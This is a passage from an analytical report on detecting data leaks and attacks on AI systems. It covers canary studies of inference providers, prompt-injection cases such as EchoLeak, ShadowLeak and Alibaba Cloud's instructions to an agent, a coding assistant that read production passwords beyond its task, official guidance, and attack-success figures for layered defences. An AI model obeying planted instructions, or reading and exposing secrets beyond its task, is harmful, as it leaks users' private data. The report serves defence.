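The scanner worked, but too late to prevent the theft. The outsider searched the samples for credentials and tested any they found, including five Dragos canaries. The company, Together, was still checking whether the samples also contained real credentials. It has since made ZDR the default for new accounts, so their old prompts aren't kept where an intruder could download them. It has also introduced short-lived or narrowly limited credentials and begun checking all proposed code changes for secrets.

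### How the router and resellers responded

On November 22, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), researchers had flagged some of these providers, and OpenRouter removed other endpoints as a precaution, so not all 125 were proven to leak. OpenRouter notified all potentially affected customers and said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

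By December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three providers. They may not be the three where Dragos found intruders, since neither company has said they are. OpenRouter's announcement links to notices from Together, Phala and Novita, but a published notice doesn't mean OpenRouter removed the company. OpenRouter acknowledges that some affected providers have published nothing.

Atlas Cloud, an American company that resells MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax. It told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed, to search their prompts and answers for keys, passwords and private links, and to revoke whatever they found. The advice is cautious, since MiniMax admits only to collecting links, but replacing a key is usually much less trouble than waiting to learn whether someone has it.

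OpenRouter now plans to run its own canary tests continuously and to check whether providers forward requests to third parties. It will require validation before it restores an endpoint's ZDR status. Until then, customers can restrict requests to ZDR endpoints and exclude providers that may store data. Turning off training in the account settings is not enough, because a provider that doesn't train on prompts may still keep them. Dragos advises customers to choose the providers themselves and to check that the privacy settings change where requests go.

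### What a canary can and cannot establish

When someone uses a canary credential, it shows that data left its intended path, but not who intended the leak. 林 (2026), in *測試逾 200 萬個提示詞 資安業者揭 3 家 AI 推理商遭駭洩漏金鑰*, a Taiwanese news report, quotes Dragos making this point. Without the provider's own records, an outsider cannot tell whether an intruder copied the provider's logs or the provider sold them.

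A canary also reveals little about how much else an attacker took. Suppose one in 10,000 of a provider's requests came from Dragos, and an attacker who copied requests regardless of their content took 200 of Dragos's. The attacker would then have taken about two million requests in all. But Dragos can't do this calculation alone, because only the provider knows how many requests it received.

The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. Let n be the number of canary prompts that a provider receives, c the share of requests that an intruder copies, and u the share of copied keys that someone tries. If each prompt's fate is independent of the others, the chance that no canary fires is

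(1 − cu)ⁿ

With 1,000 prompts, an intruder who copies 1% of requests and tries one key in ten has about a 37% chance of setting off no alarm. If the intruder copies 10% of requests, that chance falls to about 0.004%. These figures assume that thefts are independent, which is not true of thefts in short bursts. A thousand prompts sent on Monday would not catch an intruder who copies everything on Tuesday. Dragos sent about 14,000 prompts a day on average, which gave it a better chance of catching the short thefts in late October. But a thief who reads prompts for business plans and never tries a key or opens a link would still set off no alarm.

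For the same reasons, three is the minimum number of breached providers, and those where no canary fired may also have been breached. The study also can't show what share of all providers leak, because Dragos did not test a random sample.

Dragos sells security products, including threat detection and incident response, so it benefits when companies worry about their suppliers. However, its main findings have some outside support. Together confirmed that an intruder had tested five of the canaries, and MiniMax confirmed that its systems had opened links from customers' requests. Claims about the unnamed marketplace and the full extent of the three breaches have less outside support.

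Dragos recommends that developers plant canaries in their own prompts and treat any use of one as an incident. They would need to keep monitoring the canaries long after sending the prompts, because a one-week test would have missed both the link in the Feishu chat and the one an American provider opened more than two months later.

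## Case reports of leaks and attacks

Reports on single incidents can give details that field studies often lack, such as which safeguards were in place and how someone noticed they had failed. The most reliable reports are at least partly confirmed by the company involved. Microsoft published an advisory on the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot, Alibaba Cloud acknowledged sending instructions to a customer's AI agent, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance described how thieves used one of its own AI tools. Other cases are based entirely on accounts from security vendors, who may win customers when such stories spread.

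### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal an employee's mail and files through Copilot by sending the employee a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, a form of indirect prompt injection.

The email sat in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, along with internal documents, to answer a question from the employee. The planted instructions then made Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically, and the request carried the details to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to click anything and would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

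Microsoft had three safeguards against this. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, but it missed an email that read like an ordinary business request. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not catch one form of link. The software loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that could fetch content from anywhere.

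Layered defenses give less protection against an attacker who can work on the layers one at a time, as Aim's researchers did when they developed a version of their attack that needed a click before one that needed none. If three layers each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only one attack in a thousand would succeed. But if the attacker can see which layer stopped an attempt, and each layer takes about ten attempts to defeat, defeating all three takes about 30 attempts rather than 1,000.

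The link filter and the list of approved addresses were fixed rules that had gaps that engineers can close once they know about them. The classifier's failure is harder to repair because nobody can list every way of wording an instruction. Reddy and Gujral therefore recommend keeping outside emails separate from internal documents. They write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages, though using them means ignoring some useful information.

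A check on outgoing web addresses, like the one OpenAI uses for its agents, might have caught the leak. The check would have needed to examine the whole address, because the request went first to a legitimate Microsoft service.

Microsoft began fixing the flaw in the spring and finished in May, about four months after Aim reported it. It published its advisory on June 11 and rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* lists Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, so customers had no patch to install and had to wait for Microsoft to fix the flaw.

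INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft also scored it 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. These scores rate how much damage a flaw could do and how easily, so a high score is not evidence that data was stolen. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, but its classifier had missed the researchers' email and might also have missed a criminal's.

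Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection that could steal data from a deployed AI product. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, disagrees in part, calling it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The main advance was that the victim no longer had to click. Willison traces all these attacks to a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three would have stopped EchoLeak, even if no detector had recognised the malicious email.

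### Flaws in other personal assistants

ShadowLeak, a similar flaw, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account. An email with hidden instructions made the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and visit a web address that contained that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the attack succeeded every time in the researchers' controlled tests.

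The two flaws leaked data from different places. With EchoLeak, the employee's own software requested the image, so a company that monitored its computers might have recorded the request, although it would have resembled ordinary traffic going to Microsoft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the user's browser and the company's monitoring might show no trace of Deep Research's request, because it came from the provider's side. A company using such an agent depends on the provider's detectors and logs.

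In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security described a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waits for the user to click before it starts any of nine built-in tasks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the assistant did not check that the click was real, so any other browser extension could fake one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

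A detector for planted instructions would probably have missed this attack, because the fake click started one of Anthropic's own tasks. The software needed to verify who had clicked. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default and critical if the user had let Claude act without asking, since Claude would then read the data silently. Manifold is the only source for this account. Also, reading a mailbox doesn't complete a theft, because the contents still have to reach the attacker.

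The evidence for a flaw in xAI's Grok also comes from a single vendor, Adversa AI. Its *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports that asking Grok to summarise a malicious web page could send the user's chat history to an attacker, and that the attack still worked on August 19, after Adversa told xAI about it in June.

### Alibaba Cloud's instructions to a customer's agent

In the week of November 30, 2026, a developer was using an AI agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, a program for managing cloud services through typed commands. After about an hour of normal use, many requests began to fail. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), some of the error messages contained instructions for the agent.

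The messages asked for the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the address of the project's code and details of the agent's task, instructions and tools. The agent did not need any of this to carry out the developer's requests. He did not send anything back, and there is no evidence that anyone else's agent did. The company has not said whether it received any data.

The developer checked whether anyone had tampered with the connection. The server had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, and a different program got the same response when it identified itself as the official tool. The developer ran these checks on one computer, and another user could not reproduce the problem. Alibaba Cloud then confirmed the main point.

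In a statement on December 2, Alibaba Cloud said that a user's frequent requests through an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse control. The control blocked them and requested details to help distinguish suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use. The company promised to use such countermeasures only when it has conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts. The Hacker News points out that this does not fully explain the incident, because a single request from the tool could also produce the instructions. The developer's setup may have remained flagged after the earlier hour of heavy use.

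In this case, a detector's alarm led to the prompt injection. If the developer was an ordinary customer, as his account suggests, the alarm was also false. Most false alarms delay a customer or cause a request to be refused, but this one could have exposed private data if the agent had followed the injected instructions.

The agent's owner could not have relied on the sender's identity for protection. An agent shouldn't treat a message as a command from its user just because a valid certificate proves it came from Alibaba Cloud. Some classifiers might also have missed the message. Meta's Prompt Guard, for example, looks for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, and a request for technical details may not look like one. Checking the agent's outgoing message would have provided stronger evidence, since a routine cloud query doesn't need the agent's private instructions.

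### A coding assistant that exposed passwords

An assistant can also expose secrets without an attacker. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the computer's environment variables, settings that programs often use to store passwords. Some of the passwords were live. Over ten sessions, the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing passwords for production systems and tokens for HR systems.

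A detector for planted instructions does not help here, because nobody planted any. A scanner that checks tool outputs for secrets before the model reads them would have a better chance, especially if the company gives it a list of the keys in use. Scanning only the assistant's final answers could be too late, because when another company hosts the model, a password goes to that company as soon as it enters the context, and it may also stay in a log.

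The evidence for this case is thin. According to Udinmwen, the assistant's output included an admission of the leak, but models' accounts of their own past actions can be wrong, so a record of the files it opened would be better evidence. TechRadar published the article and filed it under NordLayer AI Scout, a security vendor's product, which suggests that the vendor may have supplied the case.

### The internal AI tool in the Binance theft

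On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. An AI tool helped them reach the computers they needed. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, quotes the report that Binance published five days after the theft.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But by then the attackers had learned what the engineer and his colleagues did.

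In September, the attackers approached a second engineer with a fake job offer. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding assignment containing malicious software onto his work computer. The computer's security program missed the software, which was new and disguised. On October 20, the attackers used this computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two wallet developers. One of them was the engineer whose computer Binance had replaced in June. Nine days later, they used his stolen credentials from the other developer's machine to start the theft.

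Neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) explains what the AI tool did or how the attackers controlled it. The attackers may have planted instructions for it or used it with the second engineer's access. If they used that access, an input detector would have received commands from a genuine employee's account. Monitoring the tool's actions might have worked better, because an account that suddenly reaches two wallet developers' machines deserves attention even if each command looks normal.

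Binance noticed the theft through an internal alert about large transfers. But the attackers had emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, one of the stolen currencies, in the first four minutes. They kept moving funds for nearly four hours, according to AsiaOne. Suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer, and Binance had to create new procedures to revoke the attackers' permissions while the theft continued.

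The alarm still helped. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by November 3. That is about 45% of the stolen amount. A tested procedure for revoking permissions or an alarm during the nine days when the attackers already controlled the wallet developers' machines might have saved more.

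Binance has since rebuilt the affected wallet system and the AI tool, including the tool's access controls. It has also improved its detection of unusual behaviour and added scans of employees' devices. In late November, its co-CEO, Yi He, said the company had loosened some permissions during that year's push to adopt AI. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that employees will now get only the information they need for their jobs, and that three outside companies will audit Binance's security. The loosened permissions are a plausible reason why access to one engineer's computer could lead to two others, though Yi He's statement doesn't establish that they caused the theft.

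### Who found the problems

The table compares six of the cases. The safeguards in the fourth column are inferences from how the incidents worked, since nobody has reported testing the safeguards against them.

| Case | Path out | Safeguard that failed | Safeguard that could have seen it | Source of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Image address in an answer | Input classifier, link filter and approved-address list | Check of the full outgoing address | Outside researchers |
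| ShadowLeak | Web request from the provider's side | Not reported | The same check, run by the provider | Outside researchers |
| Claude for Chrome | Built-in tasks that read private data | Requirement for a user's click | Check that the click was real | Outside researchers |
| Alibaba Cloud | Agent's reply to an error message | Customer's safeguards not reported | Check of data the agent was about to send | A customer |
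| Coding assistant | Passwords read during coding sessions | Not reported | Secret scanner on tool outputs | Unclear |
| Binance | Transfers from online wallets | Security program on an engineer's computer | Monitoring of the AI tool's actions | Binance's alert, after the theft began |

Including the Grok flaw, outside researchers found four of the seven problems and a customer found one. An operator's detector clearly raised the alarm in only one case, after the theft had begun. Together AI's scanner was also too late, and the three breached providers in Dragos's study had noticed nothing themselves.

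These numbers may understate how well operators' detectors work. In four cases, researchers found and demonstrated a flaw, so the company's detectors may have had no real attack to notice. Of the other three cases, one was discovered through a customer and one through an operator's alert, while the source of the third is unclear. Three cases are far too few to estimate how often detectors succeed. Operators are also better placed to detect some kinds of misuse. Anthropic and Google found large distillation campaigns in their own account records, which outsiders can't search.

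Selective publication also distorts how effective detectors appear. Suppose detectors stop 990 of 1,000 attempted attacks. If companies publish one in a thousand of the attacks they stop, and half of the successful attacks become public, readers will hear of about one stopped attack and five successful ones. The detectors would appear to have stopped about one in six attacks when they had stopped 99%. Published cases can also make detectors look better than they are, because companies cannot report thefts they never notice.

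Even a company's published count of the attacks it stopped can be hard to interpret. Binance says it detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. It is unclear whether that count includes the June infection, which Binance caught and cleaned up but which still gave the attackers information about the wallet team.

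## What official guidance asks for and what surveys report

Governments and standards bodies have begun to tell organisations how to monitor AI systems for information leakage and adversarial attacks. Of the main documents, only the European Union's AI Act is law, and its rule on detecting attacks does not apply until December 2027. The rest are voluntary, and some are still drafts.

### The EU's legal requirement

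Article 15(5) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires "high-risk" AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. These include poisoning of training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. A leak without an attacker, such as one caused by the wrong permissions on a salary file, fits this list less easily.

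The rule also leaves out many of the products in the case reports. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), high-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Software that screens job applicants could therefore count as high-risk, but an assistant that summarises suppliers' emails probably would not.

The requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed it. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to those built into other products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines first.

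Companies need that help because the law does not specify what a detector must achieve. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, notes that the Act barely indicates which measures are "appropriate" and suggests that companies may need to consult American guidance in the meantime.

### A European standard that requires logs but not their analysis

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, requires a company that runs an AI system to log what the system and its users do. It only recommends analysing those logs for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour, so a company could meet the logging requirement without anyone reading the logs.

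Unread logs can still help after an incident. When Atlas Cloud told its customers to search their old prompts for exposed keys, only those who had kept their prompts could. But stored prompts can also leak, as Together AI's did.

ETSI also recommends monitoring a system's internal states, for instance with activation probes, where this would help address threats. This recommendation is mostly useful to developers and companies that run their own models.

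Several of the firm requirements apply before or after an alarm. Operators must test a system before deployment, give it only the permissions it needs, and create, test and maintain plans for managing incidents and recovering from them. Such a plan might have helped Binance, which had to improvise during the theft.

ETSI requires developers that sell access to a model to protect it against attacks through that access, for example by limiting the rate of requests. Such limits work best against an attacker with few accounts, but the attackers behind the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported used many.

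The standard is voluntary despite its firm wording. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but this did not make it law. The Estonian standards body's listing, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link it to any directive or regulation, so meeting the standard does not by itself prove compliance with the AI Act. ETSI recommends that companies make sure their outside providers follow the standard, and a customer could make it binding by requiring this in a contract.

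### NIST's taxonomy and draft profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a taxonomy of attacks and is preparing two sets of more practical guidance. All three are voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues state in the taxonomy that it creates no legal requirement and gives companies no defence in court.

Vassilev and colleagues write that, after launch, classifiers can check inputs and answers, and software can compare answers with the system prompt to detect prompt theft. Logs of user activity can help an operator ban an attacker or fix a weakness. But they caution that nobody has yet shown defences against prompt theft to be rigorous, and that tests may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time or luck would find. They recommend repeating the tests after launch because both attacks and models change. They do not set an acceptable level of risk, since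 that depends on how the system is used.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) turns such advice into a list of outcomes with proposed priorities from 1 (highest) to 3. The table gives some of the outcomes for protecting an organisation's own AI systems.

| What to monitor or record | Priority | Proposed approach |
|---|---|---|
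| Running AI systems and their data | 1 | Track the AI's actions; inputs and outputs may also be monitored |
| Outside service providers | 1 | Use the same methods as for other suppliers |
| Logs | 1 | Include AI-specific settings, such as detection thresholds |
| Network traffic | 2 | Monitor AI traffic separately from other traffic |
| Employees' use of AI tools | 2 | Look for adverse events and sharing of sensitive data |
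| Evidence from several sources | 3 | Follow standard security practice |

Logging the detection threshold takes little effort and helps staff interpret changes in the number of alarms. If alarms double overnight, staff can check whether someone lowered the threshold before concluding that attacks have increased.

Dragos's study makes the advice on suppliers look weaker. Megas and colleagues write that AI raises no special considerations here because the methods of monitoring outside providers remain the same. They suggest logging requests, responses and related data. A customer's logs would show what it sent and received, but not that an intruder at the provider had copied the traffic. Canaries like Dragos's can reveal such theft, but ordinary supplier monitoring may not include them.

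The low priority for combining evidence also seems questionable for companies that offer models to the public. Anthropic relied partly on combined evidence to recognise distillation campaigns. The ranking makes more sense for a company that uses AI only internally, and Megas and colleagues assume that standard security practice already covers combining evidence.

The profile is still a preliminary draft. The public comment period closed on January 30, 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. The project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the comments as under review. The change from "AI" to "SI" in the name follows a presidential order in September that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

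### Detailed controls that do not yet cover language models

NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security measures, into sets for AI that it calls control overlays. The available text is an outline that NIST (2026) issued in January for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. Its examples are software that predicts when machines will fail and software that screens job applications. NIST plans later volumes on generative AI, AI developers and agents, and expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

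Four of the proposed controls deal directly with detection:

- Automated tools watch for attempts to mislead the model or extract information about it, and alert staff according to thresholds that the organisation sets.
- Software checks incoming data for system commands, including commands that could not run, because the system's response may help an attacker refine the next attempt.
- Operators test whether outsiders can extract information about the model or its training data, and repeat the tests more often for sensitive data.
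- Monitoring looks for activity outside the system's known limits, such as uncontrolled queries.

Only the first is in the baseline that NIST assumes an organisation already follows for systems of moderate importance, so the other three would be additions.

NIST compares the check for commands to detecting SQL injection. The comparison fits a system that reads temperatures from a machine, where a command is obviously out of place, but it fits an email assistant much less well because ordinary messages are full of requests and instructions. A company that applied the predictive-AI outline to a language model could therefore overestimate what the check would catch.

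NIST had planned to publish full drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on October 20, still offers the January outline. NIST describes the overlays as a starting point and does not require organisations to use them.

### British advice and two shared references

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that prompt injection may never be fully preventable because developers can't send commands and data to a language model separately, which is how they can largely prevent SQL injection in databases. It advises organisations to limit the harm prompt injection can do.

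The NCSC recommends recording a model's full inputs and outputs along with its tool calls. It says failed tool calls in particular may be an early sign that an attacker is refining an attack. This advice is useful because it can help defenders spot the attempts that come before a successful attack, as they did with EchoLeak. But an attacker who practises on another copy of the system would leave no failures in the victim's logs. The advice is not binding, and it conflicts with a policy of keeping no prompts, so a company has to decide how long keeping logs is worth the risk.

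Megas and colleagues' draft also refers throughout to lists from OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation, and to ATLAS, a catalogue from the US research organisation MITRE. Developers use the OWASP lists as checklists of common risks in AI applications. Security teams use ATLAS to describe attackers' methods in shared terms and plan tests against them. Neither source is a law or measures how often attacks occur.

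### What organisations report doing

Two large surveys from 2025 asked about AI security, and companies that sell security products paid for both. IBM sponsored the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, for which the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations breached between March 2024 and February 2025. Cisco's *2025 Cybersecurity Readiness Index* surveyed 8,000 business and security leaders in 30 markets.

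In IBM's survey, 13% of organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% did not know whether they had had one. Of the organisations that reported a breach, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI. Only 37% of organisations had policies to manage AI or detect its unapproved use, and 34% of those with policies regularly checked for unapproved AI, so about one organisation in eight did these checks.

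Cisco found a similar weakness, with 60% of surveyed organisations lacking confidence that they could detect unapproved AI. Both results fall well short of NIST's draft advice to monitor employees' use of AI tools. IBM's figure on access controls suggests that practice also falls short of ETSI's requirement to limit a system's permissions, at least among organisations that had already had an AI breach.

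Incident rates vary widely between surveys. Cisco reported that 86% of organisations had experienced an AI-related security incident in the previous year, while IBM reported that 13% had experienced breaches of AI models or applications. The different questions probably explain much of the gap, because an "AI-related incident" could be a phishing email that a criminal wrote with AI. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many organisations have suffered a prompt injection.

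IBM's 97% figure does not by itself show that access controls prevent breaches. It is the share of organisations reporting an AI breach that lacked those controls, or about 76 of 78 if all 600 organisations answered the question. A researcher would also need to know how many of the other organisations lacked controls. If 97% of those organisations did too, the figures would show no connection between controls and breaches. There are still good technical reasons to limit access.

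### Why better detection can produce worse survey results

Survey respondents can report only the incidents they know about. Suppose two companies each have ten leaks in a year. One has a detector that finds six, and the other learns of one from a customer. In a survey, the company with the detector would appear to have six times as many leaks. The three inference providers in Dragos's study could have honestly reported no breach until Dragos contacted them.

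The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* illustrates the difficulty on a larger scale, although it covers cyber security in general. Of the 2,180 businesses surveyed, 43% reported a breach or attack in the previous year, and the share was 74% among large businesses. Large businesses may attract more attacks, but they also tend to have more staff and software to notice them, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

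Questions about safeguards have a different weakness, which is that they don't measure how well the safeguards work. A company that says it monitors its AI could have a detector that catches most attacks or one that catches almost none, since detectors on the market differ by that much in tests. It might also have set the threshold so low that staff ignore the alarms. Official guidance does little to expose these differences. None of the detection provisions described here sets a minimum true-positive rate or a maximum false-positive rate, so an organisation can follow all of them and still not know how many attacks it misses.

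## How detection works together with the other layers

An organisation that doesn't know how many attacks its detector misses has to limit the harm a missed attack can do. Microsoft advises developers to assume that indirect prompt injection will happen and to design systems that contain and respond to it. How much a detector adds to such a system depends on what the other layers don't already handle.

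### What each layer does

A developer can train the model to resist planted instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google's researchers did this for Gemini 2.5. They paired each attack that had worked with an answer that ignored it, then trained the model on the pairs. Training protects every product built on the model, including those whose detectors miss an attack. Detectors in turn catch new attacks to train on.

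Software can also mark untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's request. Microsoft's Spotlighting method puts random markers around the text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes it. The system prompt includes an instruction not to obey text marked this way. Microsoft (2025) calls such defences probabilistic, because they make an attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out. The company prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, but describes deterministic detection of injection as an unsolved problem.

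Narrow permissions are deterministic. If the mail assistant can't open the contracts folder, no email can make it leak a contract from there. Microsoft's customers can label sensitive files so that Copilot won't summarise them. But permissions can't be narrower than the job requires, so a detector still has to watch how the assistant uses the mail and files it needs.

A system can require a person to approve risky actions. In Outlook, for example, Copilot drafts a message, but the user has to approve and send it. This only protects people if they read what they approve, and an employee who has approved fifty routine requests today will probably approve the next one without reading it. A detector can help by limiting approval requests to the actions it flags as risky.

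Restrictions on where data may go can stop a theft after earlier defenses have failed. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Gemini's software doesn't load images from outside addresses, so the last step of EchoLeak would not work there. Gemini also removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as suspicious, so a detector catches some of the links that a fixed rule would allow.

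Monitoring collects the alarms, and response limits the damage. Fixed rules also produce useful alarms. If an assistant tries to open the contracts folder while summarising emails, the permission rule stops it, but the attempt suggests that something in those emails is steering the assistant.

### Three published programmes

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's security layers for an agent that browses the web for a user. Before the agent visits a new site, a separate check determines whether the site is relevant to the task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, though the first version used only the second list.

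While the agent reads a page, a classifier checks for planted instructions, and Chrome won't act on content that the classifier flags. The planning model, which Google has trained on known attacks, proposes an action. Another model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks whether the action serves the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, so text on the page can't reach it directly. The agent must also ask the user before it visits certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password. It tries to recognise other consequential actions, such as making purchases or sending messages, and to ask before taking those too.

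The critic can miss some attacks because its view is limited. If a user asks for a birthday present and planted text changes which one the agent buys, the purchase may still fit the request. The limits on sites address a different danger, that a malicious site could use the agent to steal content from other sites or act on them. Browsers normally prevent this. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* examines seven browsers with built-in agents and finds that, in the least restrictive ones, a successful injection could make it possible.

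Microsoft arranges its layers as prevention, detection and limits on impact. Careful system prompts and Spotlighting are the prevention layer. For detection, Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages, checks outside content. Permissions, user approval and blocked data routes limit what an undetected attack can do. Microsoft published this description in July 2025, two months after it finished fixing EchoLeak. That attack showed that deterministic rules are guaranteed to block only the routes their engineers thought of.

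Anthropic uses separate layers against misuse by users and against planted instructions (prompt injection). Claude Fable 5.1, the version before the current one, screens for misuse with a cascade of classifiers like the one in Constitutional Classifiers++. In many of Anthropic's products, activation probes check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also uses a classifier by default to block potentially dangerous tool calls.

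### Tests with layers added and removed

Google's Gemini researchers tested two layers separately and together: the extra training in Gemini 2.5, and a warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal private information. The attacker tried to make the model put a user's passport number in a calendar event, and automated software kept rewriting the attack based on the results. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against Gemini 2.0 without defences and 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 with only the extra training. Adding the warning lowered these rates to 10.8% and 6.2%.

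If the training and the warning worked independently, the combined rate would be about 0.946 × 0.108, or 10.2%. The actual rate was lower, which suggests that each made the other more effective, but the two models also differ in other ways. The warning may also stop the assistant from sharing information the user wants shared, such as a passport number when booking a flight.

Neither of these layers is a detector. The researchers separately tested a filter that flags improbable text. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though the attacker had not adapted to the filter.

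The study also shows that fixed tests can exaggerate a layer's value. A fixed set of attacks that succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

Anthropic has published results with and without its injection probes. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, attempted 200 attacks on each of 40 coding scenarios. The table covers models that reason before answering.

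| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 31 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |

On Fable 5.1, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but Shade still broke 18 scenarios at least once. If every scenario had the same 2.05% risk per attempt, 200 attempts would break about 98% of them. Shade broke 45%, so the remaining risk is concentrated in certain scenarios. An operator who can identify tasks like these could protect them with narrower permissions or human approval.

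The choice of model can matter more than the added detector. Sonnet 5 without probes resisted far more attempts than Fable 5.1 with them. When Sonnet 5 answered without reasoning first, its attack success rate rose slightly with the probes, from 0.15% to 0.20%, but this difference of about four attempts in 8,000 is probably due to chance.

Gray Swan had trained Shade on these same scenarios, but against earlier Claude models, and did not retrain it against the probes. An attacker who adapted to the probes might do better, though few real attackers get 200 attempts at a scenario they have practised. The figures leave out the classifier that checks tool calls. Anthropic points out that an attack on Claude Code would have to defeat both layers, but the classifier adds less protection if it misses the same attacks as the probes.

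Results vary greatly between tests of the same model. On a benchmark of 1,804 fixed attacks, 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without injection probes, compared with 9.26% in the Shade test. The Decoder reports that attacks on a browser agent running Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. VentureBeat reports that when an older model, Opus 4.6, controlled a computer through its screen, attackers with 200 attempts got through 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

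Google also tests its Workspace products, such as Gmail and Docs, with and without each change to a defence. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes the method but gives no success rates. Microsoft's description of its own layers gives none either. Customers of both companies therefore know which layers exist but not how much each contributes.

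### How CaMeL fixes a plan in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a defence that doesn't rely on recognising attacks. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split an assistant between two language models so that the one that plans the work never reads untrusted text.

Suppose the mail assistant used CaMeL. The planning model would read the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the emails. It would write a short program to find this week's emails from the supplier, summarise them, and save a draft reply. Interpreter software would run the program and call the tools. A quarantined model, which has no tools, would read the emails and return the summary.

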